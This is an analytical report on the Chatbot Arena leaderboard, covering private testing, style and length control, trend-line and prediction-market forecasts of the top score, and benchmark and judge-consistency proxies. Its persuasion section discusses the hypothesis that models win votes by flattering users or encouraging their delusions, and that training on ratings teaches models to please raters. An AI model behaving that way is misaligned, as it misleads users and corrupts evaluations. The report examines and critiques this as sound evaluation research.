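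Private testing continues. Arena still shares the conversations with the developer, and up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model, because the policy reserves only 20% for pairs of public models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, and the publication of every private score. The 2026 policy includes neither, and the only limit Arena states is its own capacity. Readers of the November 2026 board therefore can't tell whether the leading model was its developer's only candidate or the best of thirty candidates.

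The new rules mostly address lucky scores, which fresh votes would have corrected anyway. They still let a company tune a model for Arena's voters, as long as it releases that same model. Tuning can also produce a lasting rise in the top score, because the old models on the board weren't tuned this way. If the leading developers learned to tune during 2024, the 125-point gain in the year to March 2025 may include a one-time improvement from tuning.

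### Do votes reward persuasion?

Some critics think voters reward persuasive answers rather than good ones, which would make tuning matter more. Most votes follow a single exchange, and many voters can't check a claim about medicine or history, so a confident, friendly answer may beat a correct one. Developers also train their models on human ratings of answers, which may teach the models to please the raters.

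The blog post that published the 159-points-a-year line makes this argument from mid-2025 scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1455 against a predicted 1384, DeepSeek's R1 scored 1418 against a predicted 1375, and two versions of GPT-5 scored 24 and 36 points above the line. The post notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 also do badly on Spiral-Bench, which tests whether a model encourages a user's delusions. Their scores could be high because they are unusually good at telling people what they want to hear.

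The post lists this as one of several possibilities. The fit included few frontier models, so the true trend may never have been a straight line. Reasoning models may have broken the old relationship. Arena had also changed its methods, so the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. Several of these could be true at once, and the post ends with a call for more experiments.

The alternatives explain these numbers more convincingly than the persuasion hypothesis does. The line was already 162 points below GPT-4 in 2023 (author's arithmetic), so a score above it doesn't indicate a new skill at persuasion. Two models that score high on Arena and badly on Spiral-Bench are too few to establish a link. Arena's expert prompts provide better evidence, because the people who write them can presumably judge the answers. Grok 4.1 was level with Claude Opus 4.5 on general prompts but 105 points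 behind on expert ones. This gap would be expected if some of Grok's general score came from its manner, but Grok may just be better at everyday conversation than at specialist work.

Usage data provides similar weak evidence. In April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th on Arena but first for the month on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers pay for access to many models. Willison, who used the model daily, had long been suspicious of its low Arena rank. But OpenRouter's customers mostly choose models for building software and care about price, and one large customer can change the ranking.

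Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, makes the harshest claim, that its reviewers disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes they examined. In one of its examples, the winning answer misquoted *The Wizard of Oz*. The company has an interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable, and a high rate of disagreement is expected because Arena deliberately matches models that are close. In the data of Moondra and colleagues, the majority side of a typical pair has about 64% of the votes, so two visitors voting independently on that pair would disagree 46% of the time (author's arithmetic).

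*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. It bases this conclusion on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but that paper studied private testing and access to data, not whether voters prefer persuasive answers to correct ones.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Arena first controlled its ranking for the length and formatting of answers in 2024. It reported that two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 rose substantially. Small models had competed with much larger ones partly because of how their answers were presented.

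In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the correction to an answer's tone and number of emojis, after noticing that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive. If each generation is warmer than the last and voters like warmth, the top score rises even if nothing else improves. A control for length and formatting would not remove that part of the gain. But Arena cautions that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may also be better answers, in which case the correction would also remove some real quality.

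The same problem affects *style* in general, because long answers often contain more. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines it using about 137,000 French votes on 116 models. The votes come from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government supports. The study puts formatting, length and language features, such as readability and vocabulary variety, into one ranking model and finds that their associations with votes overlap substantially. Correcting only for length would therefore also remove part of the effect of formatting, and vice versa. The study also compares the corrected rankings with other leaderboards to test whether style control brings a ranking closer to independent measures of ability, as its users tend to assume.

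People often don't realize how much length influences them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants stated what they valued in AI answers and then rated real ones. Length had the most weight in their ratings, although the survey had never mentioned it. In their comments, 32% praised detail and 12% praised brevity. Participants who asked for shorter answers more often in other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings, so the preference is partly a stable personal taste. Arena's style control uses the same length weight for every voter, so it corrects too much for people who don't care about length and too little for those who like long answers most.

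## How forecasts of the top score turned out

The best-known forecast of arena scores is a trend line from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025). The version that circulates online predicts a new frontier model's score as 159.42 × year − 321,514.88, where "year" is the release date as a decimal year. Models released since then provide a test of the line, and prediction markets have taken bets on the same leaderboard.

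### The trend line against later models

The line as drawn was too low at first and then too high. It gives 1406 for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scored 1442. It gives 1540 for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, and 1602 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out in late October. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, published the leaderboard for 23–29 November, which lists Fable 5 at 1504 ±4 and Carbon at 1527 ±10. Both of these misses are far larger than the sampling error.

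These comparisons mix two scales, because Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line before Arena changed its scoring in the summer of 2025. A rough conversion starts from GPT-4.5, which went from 1398 on the old scale to 1441 on the present one, and uses the estimate that 100 old points near the top equal about 83 new ones:

$$R_{\text{new}} = 1441 + 0.83\,(R_{\text{old}} - 1398)$$

The author calculated the forecasts from November 2025 onward and all the conversions.

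| Model | Date | Line as drawn | Line on the present scale | Actual score | Actual minus converted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (updated version) | late May 2025 | 1375 | 1422 | 1418 | −4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | mid-June 2025 | 1384 | 1429 | 1455 | +26 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Aug 2025 | 1406 | 1448 | 1442 | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 1451 | 1485 | 1486 | +1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 Feb 2026 | 1488 | 1516 | 1503 | −13 |
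| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 1540 | 1559 | 1504 | −55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 Sep 2026 | 1589 | 1600 | 1520 | −80 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 Oct 2026 | 1602 | 1610 | 1527 | −83 |

Most of the apparent surprise of 2025 came from comparing new scores with an old formula. Without the conversion, the first three models in the table were 36 to 71 points above the line, but with it only Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly above. Persuasion can therefore explain little of the original gap.

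The conversion makes the error for late 2026 slightly larger, and the conversion is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1477 on the June 2025 board, or about 1460 on the March 2025 scale. The formula converts this to 1492, but Arena gave the model 1451 in October, so a single converted score can be wrong by 40 points. The gaps between scores may also have shrunk by more than 17%. Lower on the scale, 100 old points equal only about 65 new ones, and the arena ratings used in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) fit this. If the same holds near the top, the line's forecast for 22 November 2026 is 1580, which is still 53 points too high. The forecast would be right only if 100 old points equalled 40 new ones (author's arithmetic).

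### Whose progress the line describes

Pimpale and colleagues defined the frontier as the models that no earlier model had outscored. Which models qualify depends on the list, and the earliest model in any list always qualifies, however weak it is. In a list of only open-weight models, a 2023 model can therefore count as the frontier even if GPT-4 was already far ahead of it.

The published slope almost certainly comes from a list of open models. The team's backtest used 38 models from an open-model leaderboard, and a fit to the record holders among them gives about 160 points a year (author's arithmetic), close to the 159.42 in the formula. For November 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, the formula gives 1127, about 130 points below the score the paper lists for that model.

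This explains why the line fitted the leading models so well between August 2025 and February 2026. Open models were catching up with the leaders, so their steeper line had to cross the leaders' line eventually, and it did so in the second half of 2025. The excellent fit that winter was therefore almost no help in predicting the following year's scores.

The slope has not held for open-weight models either. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was on the board by 21 August 2026. For that date the line gives 1585 on the present scale, nearly 100 points above the 1488 that IT之家 lists for K3 in November (author's arithmetic). K3 was 39 points behind Carbon, so Carbon would be expected to win 56% of the votes between them. With so little of the gap left to close, any further rise in the open record now depends mostly on how fast the whole field improves.

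### A line through the closed models

A forecaster predicting the top score should have fitted a line to the models that held it. The closed models listed in the paper, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, give a much lower slope of about 77 points a year. A line with that slope, starting from GPT-4o's score of 1285 in May 2024, reaches 1480 on the old scale by 22 November 2026. That is equivalent to 1509 on the present scale, 18 points below Carbon's actual score.

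That result depends on the starting point. The same slope gives 1501 starting from the original GPT-4 and 1559 starting from Grok 3. It also depends on which models are in the fit. A second attempt used the record holders on Arena's older boards, which were GPT-4 (1186), two versions of GPT-4 Turbo (1250 and 1256), GPT-4o (1285), the September 2024 version of ChatGPT-4o (1338) and Grok 3 (1404). A straight line through these six scores rises by 110 points a year, or by 93 without Grok 3. The table compares the forecasts, all calculated by the author, with the actual top score of 1527. All scores in the table are on the present scale.

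| Forecast | Old-scale points per year | Forecast for 22 Nov 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published line | 159 | 1619 | +92 |
| Six record holders, including Grok 3 | 110 | 1589 | +62 |
| Five record holders, without Grok 3 | 93 | 1546 | +19 |
| Closed models in the paper, from GPT-4o | 77 | 1509 | −18 |
| No change since March 2025 | 0 | 1441 | −86 |

After 20 months, the published line had predicted the top score slightly less accurately than assuming that progress had stopped in March 2025. The lines through closed models did better, but Grok 3 alone moves the forecast by 43 points.

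The standard formula for the error of a forecast from a fitted line shows how little six points can settle:

$$\text{SE} = s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

Here $s$ is the typical distance of the points from the line, $n$ is the number of points, $t$ is the forecast date and $\bar t$ is the average date of the points. For the six record holders, $s$ is 22.5 points. The last term under the root grows with the square of the distance from the data, and by November 2026 it is larger than the other two combined. The standard error is then 47 points, and the 95% interval is ±130 points on the old scale or about ±108 on the present one (author's arithmetic). The interval around the forecast of 1589 therefore runs from about 1480 to 1700. Even this is too narrow, because the formula assumes a straight trend and an exact scale conversion.

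The two lowest slopes also had small errors partly by luck. From March 2025 to November 2026 the top score rose by about 62 old-scale points a year, less than any of the fitted slopes. The line from GPT-4o came close because it was already 60 points below the leader when Grok 3 came out, and its steeper slope then made up most of the difference.

### One year at a time

Another test uses the simpler rule that the top score will rise over the next year at the same annual rate as in the most recent period. The table shows the rule's forecasts from three dates for which the leader's score on the present scale can be estimated, alongside a forecast of no change.

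| Starting date | Leader's score | Recent gain per year | Forecast a year later | Actual | Error of the rule | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1314 | 10–43 | 1324–1357 | 1441 | −84 to −117 | −127 |
| March 2025 | 1441 | 127 | 1568 | 1503 | +65 | −62 |
| November 2025 | 1486 | 68 | 1554 | 1527 | +27 | −41 |

The author calculated all the forecasts. On average, the rule missed by about 64 points and the no-change guess by 77. The rule missed by the most when the pace changed, in the fast year to March 2025 and the slower year after it. There were only three tests, and two of them overlap. Nobody could have had these exact starting scores at the time, because they rely on a scale that Arena adopted later.

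The no-change guess is nearly always too low, because the top score practically never falls except when the scale changes. The rule has erred in both directions. Forecasting a gain smaller than the previous year's would have come close in both recent cases but been far off in March 2024.

### How the markets work

Polymarket and Kalshi are exchanges where people bet on future events, including Arena leaderboard results. A typical contract pays one dollar if, say, Google has the top model at the end of the month, and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 79 cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 79%.

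Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* reprints the terms of the November 2025 market, on which people traded $7.5 million. The winner is the company whose model has the highest score on the text board at noon Eastern time on 30 November, with style control off. If two models tie, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins. Confidence intervals don't count, so a one-point lead is enough to win.

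Two of these rules matter when comparing the prices with the history of the top score. Arena's main ranking has had style control on since the summer of 2025, but the markets use the ranking without it, which sometimes has a different leader. The markets also break ties alphabetically, which favours Anthropic over every other leading developer, and Google over OpenAI or xAI.

### The race to 1500

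The best-documented question is which company would be first to reach 1500. Powerdrill, which sells an AI prediction tool, published *Which company's AI will first hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* in November 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1452. The forecast gave Google a 35% chance, OpenAI 30%, Anthropic 25% and DeepSeek 7%. It also argued that the ceiling was "solidifying" and that only an architectural breakthrough would take a model past 1500. It closed by predicting that Google would reach 1500 by the third quarter of 2025, which had already ended.

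No AI reached a score of 1500 on Chatbot Arena in 2025. Robinhood's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* includes a contract with a deadline of 1 January 2026, whose price had fallen to one cent for each of the five AIs listed, including Gemini and Claude. Anthropic won a second market that ran to 30 June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed 1500 on the main leaderboard by 11 February 2026.

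Accrue's *Which company's AI will first hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena* gives the final price of each contract in the second market and its change from an earlier, undated price. These figures imply earlier prices of 45.5% for Google, 23.9% for Anthropic, and 10.9% each for xAI and "no company by June". The earlier prices add up to 96%, which suggests they come from the same moment (author's arithmetic).

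The Brier score measures the accuracy of such a forecast by adding up the squared differences between each probability and the result, where the result is 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that gave 100% to a loser scores 2. Powerdrill's forecast scores 0.78 and the traders' prices score 0.81. Both are slightly worse than the 0.75 that giving each of Powerdrill's four companies 25% would have scored (author's arithmetic).

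The published trend line predicted the date better than either forecast predicted the company. As drawn, it reaches 1500 in early March 2026. Converted to the present scale, it reaches 1500 in the last days of December 2025 (author's arithmetic). Opus 4.6 arrived between those dates. The line crossed the leaders' actual scores that winter, which explains both its accurate timing and its good fit.

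### Who will lead

The prediction market on which model would be best at the end of 2025 had the wrong favourite for most of its history. According to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, traders on Kalshi favoured ChatGPT when the market opened in November 2024. Grok overtook ChatGPT and Gemini for two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, with a price of 35%. Gemini gained slowly over the rest of the year. Powerdrill reported that Polymarket traders gave Google a 71% chance by early November, and Gemini 3 Pro was first when the year ended.

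The favourite lost in the next quarter. In January 2026, traders on Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* (2025) gave Google a 79% chance of leading at the end of March and Anthropic 3.6%. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 a few weeks later, and it was first on the main board when March ended. If the market settled on Anthropic, the January prices have a Brier score of 1.57, while an equal split between the four leading companies would again have scored 0.75 (author's arithmetic). One miss doesn't prove that traders were careless, since an outcome with a 79% chance should fail about one time in five. But 3.6% was low for a company that could release its next flagship model at any time.

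The table compares the traders' favourites with a forecast of no change, in which the leader keeps first place and the top score stays the same. It includes only questions with a known price and a known result.

| Question | Price taken | Traders' favourite | Result | Price of the result | No-change guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader at the end of 2025 | early Nov 2025 | Google | Google | 71% | right |
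| Leader at the end of March 2026 | Jan 2026 | Google | Anthropic, on the main board | 3.6% | wrong |
| First to 1500 by June 2026 | undated | Google | Anthropic | 23.9% | wrong |
| Will Google hold first place at some point by the end of 2026? | mid-May 2026 | yes | yes, in October | 77% | wrong |
| Leader at the end of November 2026 | late Nov 2026 | Google | Google, on the board of 23–29 Nov | 97.25% | right |

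Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* gives the price for Google's return to first place, and DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* gives the last price. The traders' favourite won three times and the no-change guess was right twice, so the traders got one more question right. Only $1,874 had been traded on Google's contract in the December 31 market. The last question was also easy, because the month was almost over and Google had the top two models on the board when traders priced it at 97.25%.

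In each market on which company would lead at a given date, the favourite was the company that led when traders set the price. Favouring the current leader is sensible over a few weeks but less so over half a year. From mid-2023 to late 2026, the company in first place at the middle or end of a year was also first half a year later in four of seven cases (author's arithmetic, assuming that Google kept the lead it regained in late November 2024 until the end of that year). If that rate is typical, a leader has a slightly better than even chance of being in front six months later.

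Traders favored Anthropic to have the best model at the end of 2026. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had Anthropic at 67% in June, Google at 15% and OpenAI at 11%. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), an explainer from a Brazilian sports newspaper, reported almost the same price for Anthropic on Kalshi on 14 August, with Claude at 66.2%, ChatGPT at 14.5% and Grok at 9.4%. Traders had put $8.7 million into that market. The leaderboard seemed to support them a week later, when Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026) reported that Anthropic held the first three places on 21 August and OpenAI's best model was 18th. By late November Google held the first three places. The market settles on 31 December, so Anthropic can still win, but it would have to make up 20 points.

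### How high the score will go

Traders have also bet on the top score, and they expected much slower gains than the trend line predicted. In mid-May 2026, they put the chance that any model would reach 1550 by the end of the year at 32%, with 18% for 1600 and 10% for 1700, according to Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*. Converted to the present scale, the published line passes 1550 in mid-May and 1600 at the end of September (author's arithmetic).

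These contracts also run to 31 December, so nobody can score them yet. They use the board without style control. On the main board, Carbon was 23 points short of 1550 at the end of November. The prices for the highest scores look too high even given what was known in May. Traders gave a one-in-ten chance to a rise from about 1504 to 1700 in seven and a half months, which would have been more than the top score had gained in the previous two years. Small markets often overprice unlikely outcomes, because correcting the price ties up money for months to earn a few cents per contract.

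## Whether a developer's next score follows from its last ones

Since mid-2025, the change in Arena score from one flagship model to the next in the Opus, Gemini and GPT lines has ranged from a gain of 42 points to a loss of 19. Three of the fourteen changes were losses.

### Three lines on one board

The table follows Anthropic's Opus models, Google's top Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, all in their reasoning modes. Scores marked "est." are the author's estimates, and the dates are approximate.

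| Model | Date | Score | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1426 est. | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 1449 est. | +23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 1471 | +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 1503 | +32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 1501 | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Jun 2026 | 1482 | −19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | about 1493 | +11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | 1507 | +14 |
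| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 1444 est. | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 1486 | +42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 1489 est. | +3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Sep 2026 | 1520 | +31 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Oct 2026 | 1527 | +7 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 1433 est. | |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 1454 est. | +21 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 1436 est. | −18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 1477 | +41 |

Arena's board of 22 November gives only ranks for most older models, so their scores have to be estimated. Scores in that part of the board fall almost evenly with rank. Kimi K3 is 22nd with 1488, and DeepSeek's updated R1, whose last known score was 1418, is 138th, a drop of 0.6 points per place. This rate gives 1443 for GPT-4.5 in 96th place, against a published 1441, and 1473 for Opus 4.5 in 47th, against 1471. The estimates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 9 and 7 points below their 2025 scores, so any one estimate could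 be off by about ten points.

Two other figures are inferred. Opus 5 was outside the top fifteen in late November, so it scored at most 1493, the fifteenth-place score. Its true score may be slightly lower, since fifteenth place had 1491 on Arena's 18 November board. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also outside the top fifteen in November. It had ranked third in CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a spring 2026 copy of the board, ahead of GPT-5.4, which had 1485. Its figure of 1489 is the midpoint between 1485 and 1493.

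OpenAI's line stops at GPT-5.4 because scores for its later models have not been published. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra joined the board in April, July and September, according to Arena's changelog, but none was in the top fifteen in November. They therefore scored at most 16 points above GPT-5.4 (author's arithmetic). Astra did better on Arena's web development board, where IT之家 reports it in sixth place.

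Comparisons between model generations have to use the same reasoning setting. Opus 4.6 scored 1503 at its "High" setting and 1496 in its ordinary mode, while Opus 4.7 scored 1501 and 1494, a loss of 2 points in each case. Comparing the ordinary 4.6 with the High version of 4.7 would instead show a gain of 5, and comparing the High version of 4.6 with the ordinary 4.7 would show a loss of 9. More reasoning doesn't always raise the score. Gemini 4 Neon scored 1518 at "High" on 18 November and 1512 at the more intensive "xHigh" setting four days later, although that difference is within the margin of error.

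The choice of line matters even more. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a chart that draws on Arena's public data, gives each company one curve, merges the reasoning modes and always follows the company's highest-rated flagship. On the November scores, Anthropic's curve would go from Opus 4.6 at 1503 to Claude Fable 5 at 1504 and Opus 5.5 at 1507, skipping the three Opus models in between. A weak release can't lower such a curve, so a forecast of no change does very well on it. But the curve doesn't help a customer who wants to know how Opus 4.8 will compare with Opus 4.7.

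It is also unclear which of Anthropic's models is the flagship. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.6, and one could treat Fable as the main line from June 2026. The three Fable models scored 1504, 1502 and 1502, though the first ran at "High" and the others at "Max".

### Three simple forecasts

The simplest forecast gives the next model the same score as the developer's last one. Another adds the developer's average past jump. A third instead adds the industry's trend, which is 51 points a year for the top score since March 2025, multiplied by the time between the two releases. Opus 4.8 came two months after Opus 4.7, so the third forecast adds 8.5 points to Opus 4.7's score of 1501, for a total of about 1510, but Opus 4.8 scored 1482.

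The test covers eleven jumps, because the second method needs at least one earlier jump in each line. The table gives the average absolute error of each forecast in points. The last row replaces 51 points a year with 127, the pace in the year to March 2025.

| Forecast for the next model | Anthropic (6 jumps) | Google (3) | OpenAI (2) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 17 | 14 | 30 | 18 |
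| Plus the developer's average past jump | 13 | 22 | 39 | 20 |
| Plus 51 points a year | 13 | 5 | 25 | 13 |
| Plus 127 points a year | 13 | 25 | 19 | 18 |

By the author's calculations, the industry's trend gave the smallest forecast errors, but only with a slope that nobody knew in 2025. With the faster pace visible in the data at the start, it did no better than a forecast of no change. The developer's own record gave the largest errors, because Google and OpenAI both followed large gains with small gains or declines.

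Eleven jumps are too few to rank the methods. The 51-point trend beat the no-change forecast on seven of them, and random guessing would do at least that well 27% of the time. The order also changes when the test is limited to the four latest Opus jumps, where Opus 5 is the only model without a published score. On those jumps, the no-change forecast has an average error of 11.5 points, compared with 12.6 for the trend and 17 for the average past jump (author's arithmetic). The jumps are also not independent, since an unusually high score for one model makes the jump to it larger and the next jump smaller.

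The average past jump also uses less information than it seems to. In a sum of consecutive jumps, every score except the first and the last cancels:

$$\text{average jump} = \frac{R_{\text{last}} - R_{\text{first}}}{\text{number of jumps}}$$

For the Opus line, this is (1507 − 1426) / 7, or 11.6 points. Starting the line at Opus 4.6 gives (1507 − 1503) / 4, or 1 point. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which model comes first, and the scores between the first and last models don't affect it.

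Averaging past jumps failed for Opus 4.7. The three jumps before it were 23, 22 and 32 points, as regular as any stretch in the table, and they implied a score of about 1529. The actual score was 28 points lower, and the next model, Opus 4.8, lost another 19. IT之家 describes Opus 4.8 as built mainly for agentic programming and multi-step reasoning. If that was the aim, Anthropic may have accepted a worse result in everyday chat, which an average of past jumps could not have predicted.

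If the next Opus model arrives four months after Opus 5.5, the three methods predict scores of 1507, 1519 and 1524 (author's arithmetic). These predictions span 17 points, and the methods' average errors range from 13 to 20 points, so the next release probably won't show which method is best.

### How large a jump has to be

Some of the jumps in the table are too small to distinguish from zero. If two models have margins of error $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their errors are independent, the margin on the difference between them is

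$$m_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

In late November Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1527 ±10 and Gemini 4 Argon 1520 ±5. The margin on the difference is √125, or about 11 points, so the 95% interval for Carbon's lead was −4 to +18 points, too wide to conclude that Carbon was better. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 have smaller margins, ±3 and ±4, but the 2 points between them are still within the 5-point margin on their difference. The 19-point fall to Opus 4.8 and the 14-point rise to Opus 5.5 are probably real, since most established models on the board have margins of ±4 to ±6.

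The gap between Carbon and Argon also changed from week to week. IT之家 (2026) listed them at 1526 and 1522 for 9–15 November, a gap of 4 points that grew to 7 two weeks later. In that time Carbon's vote total fell from 4,273 to 4,255, presumably because Arena filtered some out, while Argon's rose by about 8,000. Most of the change came from Argon, which lost 2 points as its new votes came in. Carbon's margin of error will stay near ±10 until Arena shows it to more visitors.

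The number of votes needed to detect a gap between two scores is proportional to the inverse square of the gap. With $n$ votes for each model, mostly against opponents of similar strength, the margin of error on one score is about $681/\sqrt{n}$ points, and the margin on the difference is 1.41 times as large. The table shows the minimum number of votes each model needs for a measured gap of a given size to exceed its margin.

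| Measured gap | Votes needed for each model |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 2,300 |
| 10 points | 9,300 |
| 7 points | 19,000 |
| 5 points | 37,000 |
| 2 points | 232,000 |

These are the author's calculations, and they are somewhat too low because Arena's published margins are a little wider than the formula gives. They are also minimums because, if the true gap is exactly 7 points, the measured gap will be below 7 about half the time, so 19,000 votes each would be enough to detect the difference only half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about twice as many votes. Opus 4.6 has 84,109 votes and Opus 4.7 has 64,030, which is a lot by Arena's standards but far too few to reliably detect a 2-point difference.

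Measurement noise accounts for only a small part of the forecasting errors. Even someone who knew the true scores of Carbon and Argon would miss the measured jump between them by an average of 4.5 points. For two models with margins of ±5, the average miss would be about 3 points (author's arithmetic). The simple forecasts missed by 13 to 20 points, so most of their error comes from real differences between releases, and some comes from the estimated scores.

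A researcher could repeat this comparison on many more jumps using Arena's public dataset of past boards, which includes the text board with and without style control. For each new flagship from any developer, the researcher could take its score and its predecessor's from the same day's board, so no scores would need to be interpolated.

### Estimates from benchmarks

Past scores contain no information about the new model itself, but developers usually publish its benchmark results on release day, before it has an arena score. Opus 4.8 came out at the end of May and appeared on the text board on 6 June. A benchmark-based estimate would therefore be useful to an outsider for about a week.

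Benchmarks separate weak models from strong ones well but are much less useful for comparing two strong ones. Epoch AI rates GPT-5 at 150.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.6 on its benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Converted into Arena scores, these ratings would imply a tie, but Opus is about 38 points ahead on Arena, so it would win about 55% of votes between the two (author's arithmetic).

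The two measures have also had different leaders. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led its index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the arena board for about five months in 2025, so another model must have led the index for part of that time.

Changes in benchmark scores could still help predict changes in arena score between one developer's models, because some of the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may come from house styles that carry over from one model to the next. This works only if the developer keeps its style the same, and developers deliberately change it.

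### Models as judges

AutoBench uses a group of language models as judges instead of human voters. It reports that its fourth run had a correlation of 77% with Arena's leaderboard and 87% with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is built from benchmarks. The judges' preferences thus seem closer to what benchmarks measure than to what Arena's visitors like.

AutoBench's fourth run also shows that a 77% correlation can miss a large gain. It put Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 4.31, just ahead of its successor Gemini 3 Pro with 4.30 and GPT-5.1 with 4.29. A forecaster who relied on those scores would have predicted almost no change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but that was the largest Arena gain in the table.

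Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, tried a less direct method, using the model of interest as a judge instead of having judges rate it. They measured how consistently it preferred one model's answers to another's. The idea is that a capable judge will pick GPT-4's answers over a weak chatbot's on nearly every question, while a weak judge will be less consistent.

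The study used 2,800 pairs of answers from an old set of Arena votes, but not the votes themselves. The pairs covered 140 matchups between 35 models, with 20 questions per matchup. The judge first wrote a paragraph comparing the two answers, and a second prompt asked it to convert that paragraph into a choice of answer 1, answer 2 or a tie. This took two prompts because weaker judge models given only one often tried to answer the question themselves. The judges also tended to favour whichever answer came first, so each model in a matchup came first equally often.

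If $p$ is the share of a matchup that the judge awards to one of the two models, with ties counting as half, the score is

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - 4\,\overline{p(1-p)}$$

where the bar is an average over all matchups. A judge that always picks the same model within each matchup scores 1. A judge that gives one model 90% of each matchup scores 0.64, and a judge that flips a coin should score 0. With only 20 questions per matchup, a coin-flipping judge that recorded no ties would actually score about 0.05, since 20 flips rarely split exactly ten to ten (author's arithmetic). The 24 judges in the study scored between 0.09 and 0.26. The method never checks whether the judge is right, so it needs no human votes and no answer key.

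The correlation between the judges' consistency and their own arena scores was 0.91. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that they needed far fewer matchups if they chose those between the most unequal models. Ten such matchups gave a correlation of 0.88, and thirty gave the full 0.91. Even a strong judge has no consistent preference between two models that are about equally good, so matchups between them are a poor test of the judge.

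The average error is more relevant than the correlation for forecasting the next flagship. It was 35.2 points, nearly twice the 18-point error of assuming no change. Among the ten strongest judges, the correlation fell to 0.12. A straight line through the study's 24 points predicts 1310 for Llama 3.1 405B and 1264 for ChatGPT-4o. Their actual scores were 1263 and 1315, so the line ranks them in the wrong order, with a gap of almost the right size (author's arithmetic).

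The study's data include two models with direct successors, and the method did only slightly better on them. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the 70-billion-parameter model gained 40 points, and the line predicts a gain of 19. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 16, and the line predicts 42 (author's arithmetic). Both predictions have the right sign but miss by more than 20 points.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 isn't enough

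A correlation compares the size of the errors with the spread of the scores. The 24 judges ranged from 1008 to 1315, with a standard deviation of 90 points, so errors of 35 points hardly disturb the overall order. The ten leading models of November 2026 had a standard deviation of 8. If the errors stay the same size while the spread shrinks by a factor $u$, the correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

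With $r = 0.91$ and $u = 8.3/90$, this gives a correlation of 0.20. The method would then be almost useless for ordering the leaders, even if it worked as well as in the study. Guessing the average of 1509 for all ten models would miss by only 7 points, a fifth of the method's error (author's arithmetic).

The narrower spread may not fully explain the weak correlation. The ten strongest judges in the study had a standard deviation of 29 points, which gives a correlation of 0.57 under the formula, but the measured correlation was 0.12. Consistency may stop rising once a judge is good enough to spot every clear winner, because the remaining matchups are close. With only ten models, though, the difference between 0.57 and 0.12 could also be chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that the measure can't separate the best models and recommend it for smaller ones.

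The same reasoning applies to AutoBench's 77% and to any other correlation over a wide range of models. Judging whether an estimate can predict a jump requires its average error on the score differences between successive models from one developer, which neither source reports.

### The first votes

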